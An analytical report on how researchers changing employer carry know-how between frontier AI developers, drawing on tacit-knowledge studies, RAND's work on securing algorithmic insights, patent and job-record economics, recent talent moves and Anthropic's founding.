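# How Researchers Who Change Employer Spread Knowledge Between AI Developers

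## What developers know about building models, and how it travels

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability of the day. Researchers often move between these companies and take with them some of what they have learned about building models. Economists call it a spillover when one organisation benefits from knowledge that another paid for, and learning by hiring when an organisation gains knowledge by recruiting people who already have it. Both happen in many industries. In AI, they affect how long a company can stay ahead of its rivals and whether anyone can keep a dangerous method from spreading.

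How much a recruit can bring depends on what there is to know and on the form it takes.

### How a large model is made

Most leading models are large language models. These are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights in two stages, pretraining and post-training, and then deploy the model.

In pretraining, engineers gather an enormous amount of text, remove duplicates and junk, and have the network predict each fragment of text from what comes before it. After each batch of predictions, an optimisation procedure adjusts the weights to reduce the error. A large run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. Developers measure its size in compute, the number of arithmetic steps it takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Textbooks cover the basic procedure but not the choices a particular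 company has made, such as which sources it used and in what proportions, what its filters removed, how it shaped the network, and what its engineers did when a run became unstable halfway through. Staff also know which promising ideas failed, and companies rarely publish failures.

Post-training makes this text predictor useful to people. Developers train the model on examples of good answers, then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. The grader may be a person, a second model trained on people's preferences, or, in mathematics and programming, software that checks the answer. In an August 2025 interview on the podcast Cheeky Pint, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described pretraining as learning by imitation and reinforcement learning as learning by trial and error.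 Reinforcement learning produces reasoning models, which work through a problem in a long chain of intermediate text before they answer. The unpublished parts of post-training are the collection of tasks, the design of the graders, and the techniques that stop a model from scoring well without doing the task.

Deployment means running the finished model for customers at an affordable cost. Engineers store the weights as less precise numbers to save memory (quantisation), or use a small model to draft text that the large one checks (speculative decoding). Researchers have published both ideas, but each company usually keeps private how it combines them and tunes them to its hardware.

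*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for how much they make public about their models. The average was 40.69, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, xAI and Midjourney scored 14, and a middle group that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta averaged 36. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their training compute, and how people use the finished models and with what effect. Some of the fall may come from changes in method, since the team rewrote many of the indicators and changed the list of companies. But some companies also stopped disclosing information they had previously made public. AI21 Labs, one of the more open companies, gave its training compute in 2024 (6 × 10²³ FLOP) but not in 2025. Even a company that scores well discloses far less than a rival would need to reproduce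 its model. For one indicator, a company has to name its five largest sources of a given type of data, which would not tell a rival how to clean or mix them.

### What counts as an algorithmic insight

The research organisation RAND has tried to sort this private knowledge by how easily it escapes. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, define algorithmic insights as the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems, for example by making them more capable or cheaper to run. They leave out the weights themselves, raw datasets, and knowledge that is already public. What remains falls into three classes:

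- Pretraining and training-time insights include network designs, ways of keeping training stable, methods of cleaning data, and scaling laws, which predict how a model will improve with more compute and data.
- Post-training insights include reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences steer the model, and cheap methods of adapting a model by changing only a small part of it.
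- Inference and deployment insights make a trained model faster, cheaper or better at the moment of use.

The classes overlap. For example, distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of another, appears in the report both as a training method and as a way to cut running costs. The classes are still useful because they roughly match the teams people work in, and therefore what a departing employee is likely to know.

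Together, these insights save a lot of compute. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. That is a factor of 2^(12/8), or 2.8, per year. If we round this to threefold a year, a developer six months ahead of a rival on every method would need 1/√3, or 58%, of the rival's compute for the same result. This is an upper bound on what a six-month lead would save at that rate, because no developer is likely to lead on every method at once.

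The RAND team names four properties that shape how an insight leaks: its size, who inside the company needs access to it, the medium in which it exists, and whether outsiders can observe it. Transferability and shelf life affect how much a rival would want it. Insights vary widely. One example is a 2022 finding by DeepMind researchers that, for a fixed amount of compute, developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Another is a complete training pipeline, the software that turns raw data into a trained model.

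| Property | A finding that fits in a sentence | A training pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Size | One sentence, plus a few numbers | Tens of thousands of lines of code |
| Access | Everyone who plans a training run | Many engineers, most of whom need only a part |
| Medium | Memory, a slide, a chat message | Code, settings, documents, and the habits of a team |
| Observability | Visible if a developer publishes model size and quantity of text | Mostly invisible from outside |
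| Transferability | Works for almost any language model | Partly tied to one company's chips and software |
| Shelf life | Until a rival runs similar experiments | Probably longer, though new hardware dates it |

A researcher who knew the finding before publication could have passed it on in conversation, without copying a file and perhaps without meaning to. Nobody can memorise the pipeline, so someone who wants all of it has to steal the code or rebuild it. But most insights exist in several forms at once, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out. The same training recipe may be recorded in code and internal documents and remembered by the people who wrote it. An engineer who leaves without any code still remembers which parts caused trouble and why the final design looks as it does, which can save a new employer a lot of time.

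The RAND team found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how much information it contains, so developers can't count on their most valuable insights being too bulky to leak easily. The team's example is the attention mechanism, which is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call and is part of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

RAND's framework is based on expert judgment. At a workshop in May 2025, twenty specialists rated how feasible each route of leakage was for attackers of different strength. They considered former employees a feasible source even for the weakest attacker on the scale, roughly one person with a few days and $1,000. The ratings don't measure how often former employees have actually passed anything on. The RAND team adds that a training recipe is of little use to someone without the compute, data and engineers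 to apply it. Rival frontier developers have all of these, so they can do more with a leaked insight than most thieves could.

### Tacit knowledge and the TEA laser

Some of what engineers know is never written down. The sociologist of science Harry Collins (2001) defines tacit knowledge as knowledge or abilities that scientists can pass on by personal contact but have not set out, or cannot set out, in formulae, diagrams or instructions. He had come to the idea thirty years earlier through a small study of physicists, which remains one of the clearest demonstrations that written information can be insufficient.

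Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, studied the spread of a gas laser, the transversely excited atmospheric pressure carbon dioxide laser, or TEA laser. A Canadian defence laboratory, which he calls "Origin", first ran one in 1968, kept it secret for two years and announced it in early 1970. The laser was neither large nor expensive. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built one could put together the simpler version in a few days. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built or were building one, interviewed people at each, and later visited the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain. He reports that nobody he spoke to had managed to build a working laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished internal reports to hand, though several had tried.

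The laboratories that succeeded in copying the laser had all been in touch with a laboratory that already had one running. Collins mapped twelve links that had carried the useful information. Four involved people moving temporarily, on fellowships, student placements or periods of work at the source laboratory. The other eight relied on visits and telephone calls, which often didn't work at the first attempt. A group would look at a working laser, go home, fail to build one, and call again. The informant also had to have built a laser. Two of Collins's interviewees described failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never made one.

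Written instructions for the laser left out details that builders needed. In an interview with Physics Today, Collins gives the example of a heavy capacitor. The circuit diagram shows it connected to the top electrode, so a builder working from the diagram puts it on the bench. The connecting lead is then too long, its inductance is too high, and the laser does not work. Anyone who had visited a successful laboratory would have built a metal frame to hold the capacitor up near the electrode. Even the experts did not always know which details mattered. One source laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which a British group found impossible. Meanwhile, another British group had filed the electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers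 worked. Collins estimates that not knowing this wasted perhaps six months and £2,000.

Rivalry made it even harder to learn from a visit. Nobody refused a visit outright, but scientists who feared competition answered only the questions they were asked, and visitors often did not know enough to ask the right ones. One scientist told Collins that he had always given "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth".

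Seven laboratories and one device are a small base of evidence, and Collins says he chose a field well suited to his argument. A later case supports the same conclusion. Western laboratories took about twenty years to repeat Russian measurements of how little vibration energy sapphire loses, and Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, attributes the delay partly to missing tacit knowledge. Unlike a laser, code can be copied exactly, so copying a stolen or published program doesn't introduce errors like a misplaced capacitor. But the program still has to run on different machines with different data, and someone has to judge whether an odd result at the start of a two-month run is harmless. That skill probably passes between AI developers much as laser-building passed between laboratories.

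Better documents can partly make up for a lack of personal contact. By 1974 a journal had printed instructions for one version of the laser, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, although the American group that set out to follow them began by telephoning the authors. Eight of the twelve links in the study did not require anyone to change jobs, even temporarily. If a few visits and phone calls can pass on tacit knowledge, hiring is only one way to get it.

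### Simple ideas and hard engineering

AI executives make a similar distinction. John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe and host of Cheeky Pint, reminded Amodei of an earlier remark about secrets worth $100 million that amount to a few lines of code, and asked how a company could then keep a lead. Amodei replied that such secrets exist but matter less as the field matures. He said a simple idea, such as a small change to the transformer, tends to become common knowledge soon because others hear of it or find it independently. He described things that are hard to implement, tedious or dependent on know-how as "more collective", and so harder to leak and easier to defend.

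If Amodei is right, the effect of a move depends on how many people make it. A single researcher can bring the simple ideas immediately, but the new employer would soon have had them anyway, so it gains a few months. To get know-how that is spread across a team, a rival would have to hire much of the team.

As chief executive of a company that raises money from investors, Amodei had every reason to describe its lead as defensible, and he gave no examples that outsiders could check. He also conceded that secrets continue to leak, and said that Anthropic responds by telling staff only the secrets they need for their own work (compartmentalisation) and by trying to keep them from leaving.

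The laser study contains a small counterexample to the first half of his distinction. The British government laboratory that Collins calls "Grimbledon", and a French one, were no more than six months behind Origin in building the more complicated version of the laser. The simpler version, which looks obvious in hindsight, seems not to have occurred to either of them. So a simple idea is easy to pass on, but others may not think of it soon. In AI, where thousands of researchers try variations on the same network design, independent discovery is probably faster than it was among a handful of laser laboratories. The value of a recruit who knows a simple secret depends on how much faster, which is an empirical question.

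### The channels between developers

A change of employer is one of at least seven ways in which knowledge can pass from one developer to another.

- People move. A recruit brings memory and judgment, and may not realise that a particular piece of knowledge is a former employer's secret, a risk that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stress.
- People talk, at conferences, at parties and online. Sometimes the listener is steering the conversation on purpose.
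- Developers publish papers and technical reports. Authors choose what to leave out, and a member of the Origin laboratory told Collins that an article always gave enough to prove the feat and never enough to repeat it.
- Some developers release open models, whose weights anyone can download. The files reveal the design of the network and very little about the data or the training. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all release models this way, and as Wan and colleagues found, they averaged only 30 out of 100 for transparency.
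- Distillation requires access to a rival's model and no contact with its staff.
- Developers share suppliers. A firm that sells training data, software or computing services to several of them may learn something about how each one works.
- Outsiders break in, or insiders copy files. In 2025 US prosecutors charged a former employee of a large technology company with uploading its confidential technical information and leaving to start a company of his own.

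A developer can also learn something just from the fact that a rival has succeeded. Most of the British physicists first heard of the TEA laser from a short note in *New Scientist*. The note did not include instructions for building one, but they now knew that it was possible. People had told the inventors for years that the principle could not work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues class the concept of the reasoning model as this kind of insight, one that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer.

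All this makes it hard to tell what any particular move contributed. Suppose one developer releases a model with a new ability in January and a second developer matches it in September. In between, the second hires three people from the first. It also reads the first developer's technical report, tests the model thousands of times, downloads an open imitation that a third company released in May, and buys training problems from a supplier that serves both. Its own staff may have been working on the same idea since the previous year. The recruits could have supplied the whole method, saved two months, or made no difference, and the two finished models would look much the same in each case.

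Some kinds of evidence can help show whether a developer copied a method or discovered it independently. Dated internal records might show that work began before the recruits arrived. If the second developer's method repeats a choice that the first made for no technical reason and that no outsider could see, copying becomes much more likely than independent discovery. A comparison with developers that hired nobody from the first company also helps if they had similar compute and talent. Often they did not, because the companies that recruit most heavily also tend to spend the most on everything else.

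Collins worked under far better conditions. He studied a handful of laboratories, could interview people at each one about recent events, and could compare the designs of their lasers. He could also tell whether the knowledge had reached a laboratory by whether its laser worked. Even so, he doubted that scientists could reliably say where their ideas came from, and cited a physicist's remark that many people forget within six months who suggested an idea to them. Frontier AI developers, by contrast, let few outsiders see their code or records, and a recruit who brought a former employer's secret has a legal reason not to say so.

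## What employment records show about AI staff who change employer

Outsiders can rarely tell what a single recruit brought to a new employer, so economists compare thousands of moves to see whether companies that hire from knowledgeable firms later do better or use those firms' ideas. They have studied engineers and inventors this way for decades. Two large studies now apply the method to AI staff, but most of the companies in them are ordinary employers such as banks, retailers and manufacturers. There is much less evidence on moves between frontier developers.

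### Patents as a trace of knowledge

Economists have long suspected that staff carry knowledge to rivals. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, argued that information is hard to own because anyone who uses it productively reveals some of it, and anyone who buys it can reproduce it at little or no cost. He named staff who change employer as one route by which it spreads. He thought the law could only partly block that route, because it is hard to define one item of information precisely enough to distinguish it from similar ones. He also saw a benefit in this spread, since ideas cost little to pass on and society gains most from an existing idea when everyone can use it. But a company that cannot keep its ideas to itself has less reason to pay for research.

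Economists use patents to test whether staff carry ideas between employers. A patent names its inventors and usually the company that owns it, and it cites earlier patents. If an engineer's name appears on one company's patents until 1995 and on another's from 1997, the engineer probably moved in between. If the second company then starts citing the first one's patents more often, it has probably begun to use the first one's ideas. *Recruiting for Ideas* (Singh and Agrawal, 2010) acknowledges that citations are an imperfect measure, because applicants add some to avoid litigation and patent examiners add many that the inventors never chose. In large samples, though, citations match other evidence of knowledge flow quite well.

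Almeida and Kogut's *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks* (1999) traced citations to important semiconductor patents. It found that knowledge stayed local in only some regions, above all Silicon Valley, and more so where engineers often moved between local firms. This fits Arrow's argument, but Silicon Valley differs from other regions in many ways besides how often its engineers change jobs.

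Some hires transfer more knowledge than others. *Learning-by-Hiring* (Song, Almeida and Wu, 2003) studied engineers who left US companies for foreign ones. The new employer was more likely to pick up the old employer's knowledge when it relied less on its own past inventions, when the engineer's expertise was far from its own, and when the engineer worked outside its core technologies. A frontier developer that hires a rival's pretraining specialist to work on pretraining does not meet the last two conditions, so such hires may teach it less than people assume. But the study measured knowledge transfer through patent citations, which would miss some of the most useful things a specialist can pass on, such as a warning that a certain design becomes unstable in a long training run.

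A weakness of most early studies is that companies tend to recruit inventors whose work already interests them, and they might have used that work anyway. Singh and Agrawal found that hiring companies cited their future recruits' patents unusually often even before the move. To allow for this, they paired each recruit's patents with similar patents by other inventors and compared how citations to the two groups changed after the move. The hiring company's citations to each of the recruit's earlier patents rose from 0.0140 a year to 0.0396. The increase was about 202% after adjusting for trends in the paired patents. Even this method can't fully isolate the effect of the hire, because a company entering a new field might both hire an expert and read more of that field's patents.

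Almost half of the increase in citations came from recruits citing their own earlier work. Inventors who had not collaborated with the recruit accounted for only about a third of it. Singh and Agrawal expected the recruit's share to shrink as colleagues absorbed the knowledge, and were surprised at how little it shrank. So a company that hires an inventor can use the inventor's ideas, but much of the knowledge stays with one person, who can leave again.

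Knowledge also flows back to the company an employee leaves. According to *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot?*, semiconductor companies that lost employees became more likely to cite the patents of the companies that hired those employees. Former colleagues presumably stay in touch and learn from each other, much as the physicists in Collins's laser study did by telephone.

None of this carries over easily to AI, because a method that a developer keeps secret never appears in a patent. Academic papers provide another way to track researchers, since they name each author's employer. In *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021) used a collection of 786,118 AI papers to follow researchers from universities into companies such as Google, Microsoft and Facebook. The researchers' citations rose after the move, then declined the longer they stayed, which the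 team took as a sign that the researchers' knowledge was becoming private. But researchers who stop publishing disappear from these records. The two large studies of AI staff use job histories instead.

### Where AI staff went between 2010 and 2022

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, started from about 535 million employment records in 58 countries, held by the data company Revelio Labs. Each record gives a job title, an employer, start and end dates, and sometimes a description of the work. The team counted a job as an AI job if its title or description matched at least one of 213 search terms. When someone left an AI job at one company and next appeared at another, the team recorded a move, dated to the start of the new job. They treated subsidiaries as part of their parent company, so a transfer between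 Google DeepMind and the rest of Google doesn't count. They kept only moves between stock-market-listed companies headquartered in the same market (the United States, Europe or Southeast Asia).

The 213 terms include "machine learning" and "reinforcement learning", but also "semiconductor", "virtual reality" and "fraud detection", so the study's AI staff range from neural-network researchers to bank analysts. A profile that lists only "member of technical staff", a common title at AI companies, matches none of the terms and counts as non-AI.

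AI recruits increasingly went to a small group of companies, but its membership changed often. Li and colleagues defined these central companies as the top tenth in each market by network position, a measure of how many AI staff a company hires and from whom.

| | AI staff | Other staff |
|---|---|---|
| Share of recruits going to the top tenth of hiring companies, 2010 | 55.8% | about 83% |
| The same, 2022 | 73.0% | about 83% |
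| Central companies still central a year later, United States | 72.6% | 90.5% |
| The same, Europe | 66.9% | 91.0% |
| The same, Southeast Asia | 32.0% | 79.8% |

Some of the change in the first two rows probably reflects how few AI moves there were early on. In 2010 only eight Southeast Asian companies recruited any AI staff in this sense, and all eight recruited the same number. When most companies hire one or two people, the top tenth can't have a very large share. Small numbers also make the rankings unstable. A company with AI staff received fewer than two AI recruits in an average year, compared with about 156 other recruits, so a few hires could move it into or out of the central group. Even in 2022, AI hiring was less concentrated than other hiring.

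Li and colleagues also tested whether past hiring helps a company hire more. They estimated that a US company that had already hired twice as many AI staff as another went on to hire about 2.06 times as many. For other staff, the figure was about 1.95. The advantage is small, and it may come from whatever first made the company attractive.

The study's most striking claim is about money. To measure network position, the team used PageRank, a method that Google developed for ranking web pages. Each company's score is

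PR(i) = 0.15/N + 0.85 × Σ PR(j) × w(j→i)/s(j)

where N is the number of companies, w(j→i) is the number of AI staff who moved from company j to company i that year, and s(j) is the number who left company j for any other company in the network. In words, each company passes 85% of its score to the companies that hire its AI staff, in proportion to how many each one takes. If ten people leave a company and three go to the same rival, that rival receives three-tenths of what the company passes on. A recruit from a highly ranked company therefore raises the score more than a recruit from an obscure one, as long as the highly ranked company isn't losing staff in every direction.

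When a company's score (on a logarithmic scale) rose by one standard deviation, its enterprise value was about 2.3% higher the following year. Enterprise value is roughly what it would cost to buy the whole business, including its debts. The estimate comes from 3,329 companies and accounts for the size of their AI and non-AI workforces, their assets and their cash. Li and colleagues then compared each company that had risen sharply in the ranking with a similar company that had not. In the years that followed, the companies that rose were worth about 10% more, though the margin of error was wide.

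Neither result directly measures knowledge. The team could see who moved and what investors thought a company was worth, but not whether recruits taught their new colleagues anything. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, a company with good prospects attracts both engineers and investors. Its value could therefore rise even if its recruits contributed only their own labour. The link with the next year's earnings was weaker and could be due to chance. In the same equation, companies with more AI staff had slightly lower values, which would be odd if these numbers measured the worth of AI expertise. When the team added a company's earlier value to the equation, the estimate for network position fell to 1.2% and was only marginally significant.

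The study also misses most of what matters for frontier developers. OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares, so a researcher who moved from Google to either of them doesn't appear. The database runs to 2024, but Li and colleagues stopped at 2022 because its coverage of moves gets worse after that. Their figures therefore predate the generative AI boom that followed ChatGPT's release in November 2022, as well as later hiring such as Meta's recruiting drive of 2025. The link with company value may already have been weakening. The estimate for 2018 to 2022 was less than half the one for earlier years and indistinguishable from zero, although the difference between the two periods could be due to chance.

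### Whether it matters where recruits come from

In *AI Spillover is Different*, Wang, Feng and Sun (2025) examined more directly whether recruits bring something useful. They also used Revelio's data, about 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023. They identified some 1.2 million AI workers by keyword and traced moves into 3,502 listed US companies. The recruits' previous employers could be private companies or universities.

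The team scored each hiring company by how AI-intensive its AI recruits' previous employers were. If a company hires three AI workers from a firm where 2% of staff work on AI and one from a firm where 0.4% do, its score is the weighted average, 1.6%. They then added this score to a standard production function, an equation that relates a company's sales to its capital, materials and labour. If two companies have the same inputs but the one that recruits from more AI-intensive firms sells more, its recruits may have brought knowledge with them.

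Wang and colleagues estimated a coefficient of 0.005 for AI spillovers. Doubling the score was associated with about 0.35% more sales, or $27 million a year for a company with the sample's average sales of $7.8 billion. They describe AI spillovers as two to three times as large as those from ordinary information technology (IT), but only after adjusting for the small number of AI workers. Earlier studies put the IT figure at 2% to 3%, compared with 0.5% for AI. Since IT workers make up about 2% of the workforce and AI workers about 0.2%, AI spillovers are larger relative to their share of staff but smaller in total. When the team added recruits from non-AI IT jobs to their own equation, the AI coefficient fell to 0.002 and the IT coefficient was 0.005.

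Wang and colleagues also found that the benefit depended on how the previous employer was organised. They looked at whether it had a flat structure, with few layers of management, and whether it used the "lean startup" method, in which teams build a rough version of a product, test it on users and revise it. Once they controlled for either feature, the previous employer's AI intensity no longer mattered by itself. Recruits from flat or lean companies seemed to account for all of the gain.

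Their explanation is that flat, lean companies produce generalists. An AI specialist in a rigid hierarchy may tune one model and never see how customers use it. In a small team that runs weekly experiments, the same person learns where the data come from, what breaks in use and how to fix it, and can apply that knowledge at another company. As evidence, they show that recruits from flat and lean companies tended to have several job titles at once and to get larger pay rises when they moved. Companies that hired these recruits also registered trademarks and obtained patents at shorter intervals.

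The explanation is plausible, but its measures are weak. Wang and colleagues scored flatness by dividing a company's headcount by the number of management levels in its job titles, capped at twelve. A corporation with 60,000 employees and twelve levels would score 5,000, while a start-up with 60 employees and four levels would score 15. A high score may therefore mostly reflect company size. If so, the correct conclusion could be nearly the opposite of theirs, that recruits from big companies bring more. The values they report run only from 0 to 12, which the formula does not explain unless they rescaled the scores. The lean score counts job descriptions with words such as "validation", "verification" and "testing", which conventional laboratories and factories also use. When the team put both features into one equation, only flatness remained significant.

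A more general problem is that the study mainly compares different companies in the same industry, not the same company before and after it changed where it recruited. A well-run company may both sell more and attract people from better employers. Wang and colleagues tried two workarounds. The first used differences in how strictly the states that recruits came from enforce non-competes, contract terms that bar leavers from joining a rival. These rules affect who can move, and the hiring company does not control them, but it still chooses where to recruit. The second used the recruiting patterns of the companies that its recruits had left. Both again gave positive estimates, which makes a coincidence less likely but does not rule out better management as the cause.

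If the team is right about generalists, the kind of compartmentalisation Amodei describes at Anthropic should reduce how much knowledge a departing employee can pass on.

### Moves between frontier developers in 2025 and 2026

The best available figures on frontier developers come from Zeki Data, a British data company that in August 2026 compiled public information on 20,900 research and advanced-engineering staff at ten companies. Nolan (2026) reported the company's analysis in the Fortune article *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. Of the people in these roles who left Google DeepMind in the previous twelve months, about 60% joined one of three competitors, with 25% going to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. The article doesn't give the number of people behind these percentages.

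Zeki also compared how many people each developer hired with how many it lost.

| Developer | Hires per departure | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | not reported |
| Google DeepMind | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |

DeepMind's ratio was about 12 in the second quarter of 2023, so its position has clearly worsened. But the ratio is a poor guide to staff loyalty, because it depends heavily on growth. If two companies each lose 10% of their staff in a year, but one grows by 150% and the other by 30%, the first has hired 16 people for each departure and the second four. The table also compares a full year at three companies with a single later quarter at DeepMind.

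Nolan also reports that Zeki found a net loss at DeepMind of specialists in large language models and multimodal systems, which handle images or sound as well as text. These specialists made up 19.2% of leavers and 15.6% of joiners, but those shares don't show whether their number fell. If DeepMind hired two people for each one who left, then for every 100 leavers it lost about 19 such specialists and gained about 31. It probably ended the year with more of them, though a newcomer doesn't replace what an experienced colleague knew about DeepMind's own models.

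In June 2026, Noam Shazeer, who co-led DeepMind's work on its Gemini models, left for OpenAI, and a day or two later John Jumper left for Anthropic. Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein shapes. Google had earlier paid more than $2 billion to bring in Shazeer and part of the team from his start-up Character.ai, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026).

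Shazeer is best known for co-writing the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. OpenAI did not need to hire him to learn about that design, because the paper was public and OpenAI had built its models on it for years. But as a co-lead of Gemini, he would also know things that papers don't reveal, such as how Google trained its recent models and which approaches had failed. Axios suggests that researchers like these also bring judgment about which ideas to pursue, experience of running enormous experiments, and the ability to attract other scientists. After Jumper moved to Anthropic, for example, two more AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed him. By Zeki's count, 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 authors have left DeepMind. None of these reports, however, gives evidence that a particular method reached OpenAI or Anthropic through such moves.

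Money was only part of the reason for leaving. Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan about cash-heavy offers from Meta and Microsoft and the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before they went public, but also about low morale and frustration with Google's place in the AI race. In 2025 DeepMind had tightened its publication rules, delaying some sensitive papers by six months, to stop competitors from benefiting from its research. Zeki's researchers think this may have weakened one of the lab's main attractions for scientists. If they are right, the rules made rivals more likely to learn from DeepMind's staff, even while limiting what they could learn from its papers. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but it is weak evidence because so much else changed at DeepMind in those years.

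Some people return to a company they have left. Barret Zoph rejoined OpenAI from the start-up Thinking Machines Lab in 2026 and then left OpenAI a second time. Lilian Weng, another of the start-up's co-founders, was reported to be returning to OpenAI soon afterwards, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). A returning researcher can bring knowledge from the second employer back to the first. Constant movement also harms the company left behind, since long research projects depend on teams that know how to work together.

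Nobody has published a reliable census of these moves. Developers don't release lists of joiners and leavers, and people may update their online profiles late or not at all. Zeki says it may undercount staff for this reason. It also leaves out managers and executives, who often know the most about a developer's plans. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) maps the links between people and organisations in the field and places OpenAI at the centre, as the origin and destination of more moves than any other organisation. But its links include investments and research collaborations as well as jobs, so a central place on the map doesn't necessarily mean that many people changed employer. Even a complete list of moves wouldn't show what each person had worked on. Two people with the title "member of technical staff" might leave the same developer for the same rival, even though one designed reinforcement-learning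 tasks and the other maintained the website.

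## Leavers who founded new developers: Anthropic and Thinking Machines Lab

Sometimes several researchers leave a frontier developer together and start a rival. At first, all of the new company's knowledge comes from its founders, its early recruits or public sources. Two such groups left OpenAI. One founded Anthropic in 2021 and trained a large language model within a year. The other founded Thinking Machines Lab, which announced itself in February 2025. It took about seventeen months to release a large model of its own and lost four of its six co-founders over roughly the same period.

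### What Anthropic's founders had done at OpenAI

Anthropic's seven co-founders were Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. All had worked at OpenAI, where Dario Amodei was vice-president of research until the end of 2020. According to *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025), they were reportedly worried that OpenAI was scaling up its technology without sufficient safeguards. Dario Amodei explained the decision more generally in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, saying that it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision and better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own.

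Five of the seven co-wrote *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. At least three more of the paper's 31 authors went to Anthropic. According to a note in the paper, Brown and Benjamin Mann worked on the training software, Mann and Alec Radford collected and filtered the text, Kaplan and McCandlish used scaling laws to guide the choice of model size and data, and Dario Amodei led the research. Of these six, only Radford did not join Anthropic. The company therefore began with people who had worked together on a very large training run and had done most of its main jobs.

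Several of them had also worked out the scaling laws. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many small models and found that prediction error falls along a smooth curve as models grow. If neither data nor training time is a constraint, the error L of a model with N weights is roughly

L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Doubling the number of weights cuts the error by about 5% (2^−0.076 ≈ 0.95). Such curves also let a developer check with little compute whether a design change is worth keeping. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic says these results helped justify the decision to train GPT-3.

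The founders had also worked on training models with human feedback. Brown and Dario Amodei co-wrote a 2017 paper on training simulated robots using people's preferences, and a 2019 paper on applying the method to language models.

OpenAI had published all of this work, so competitors could read about the scaling laws. Anthropic's founders also knew from experience how far to trust them.

### A large model within a year

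Anthropic's founders could not take OpenAI's code, weights, datasets or access to the supercomputer Microsoft had built for it. They raised $124 million in May 2021 and had to write new training software and assemble new data.

By December 2021 Anthropic had a family of models, the largest with 52 billion weights. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) report in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* that the largest model was trained on 400 billion tokens, the fragments a model divides text into. Much of the data came from public sources, including filtered web pages and parts of the Pile, a free collection of text. The team cited OpenAI's scaling-law paper for the proportions of its networks, so some of what it reused from OpenAI was already public.

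Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so this model needed around 6 × 52 billion × 400 billion, or 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, about 40% of GPT-3's total. The run would have taken about 280,000 chip-hours on the Nvidia A100, a leading chip of the time, at 40% of its top speed. At $3 to $4 per chip-hour, it would have cost around $1 million, less than 1% of the company's first funding round. Experiments, failed runs and salaries must have cost far more.

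Anthropic also needed a new operation to collect human feedback. It hired crowdworkers to chat with its models and choose the better of two replies, then used their choices in reinforcement learning. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes retraining the models about once a week on fresh comparisons. The paper came out in April 2022, about five weeks after OpenAI's paper on the method behind its InstructGPT models. According to *Core Views on AI Safety*, the first version of Claude, Anthropic's main model, dates to spring 2022, but Anthropic did not release Claude to the public until March 2023.

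This is fast, but other companies built models of similar size without a team from OpenAI. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, released Jurassic-1, with 178 billion weights, in August 2021. Meta released a copy of GPT-3 in May 2022. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) report in *OPT* that hardware failures forced Meta's engineers to restart the training run by hand at least 35 times in two months. When training became unstable, they went back to an earlier saved version and lowered the learning rate, which controls how far each adjustment moves the weights. The finished model performed roughly as well as GPT-3.

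So experience with GPT-3 was not necessary to train a model of that size. It probably saved Anthropic time and helped it avoid mistakes, but nobody has measured how much. The founders' experience may have mattered more in research on human feedback, where fewer groups were working and Anthropic published almost as soon as OpenAI did.

### What a group carries that a single recruit cannot

If a model's error suddenly rises in the third week of a training run, a recruit from another developer may remember a similar case caused by a batch of corrupted text. But to act on this, the team needs to know which text the model was training on that day and whether a faulty chip could produce the same pattern, and whoever is in charge has to decide whether to believe the recruit. A team that has dealt with such a problem before already knows whom to ask and how much to trust the answer.

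Amodei called this sort of knowledge "more collective". It includes habits nobody would think to explain to a newcomer, such as how many small experiments justify a large one or when to stop a run that looks bad.

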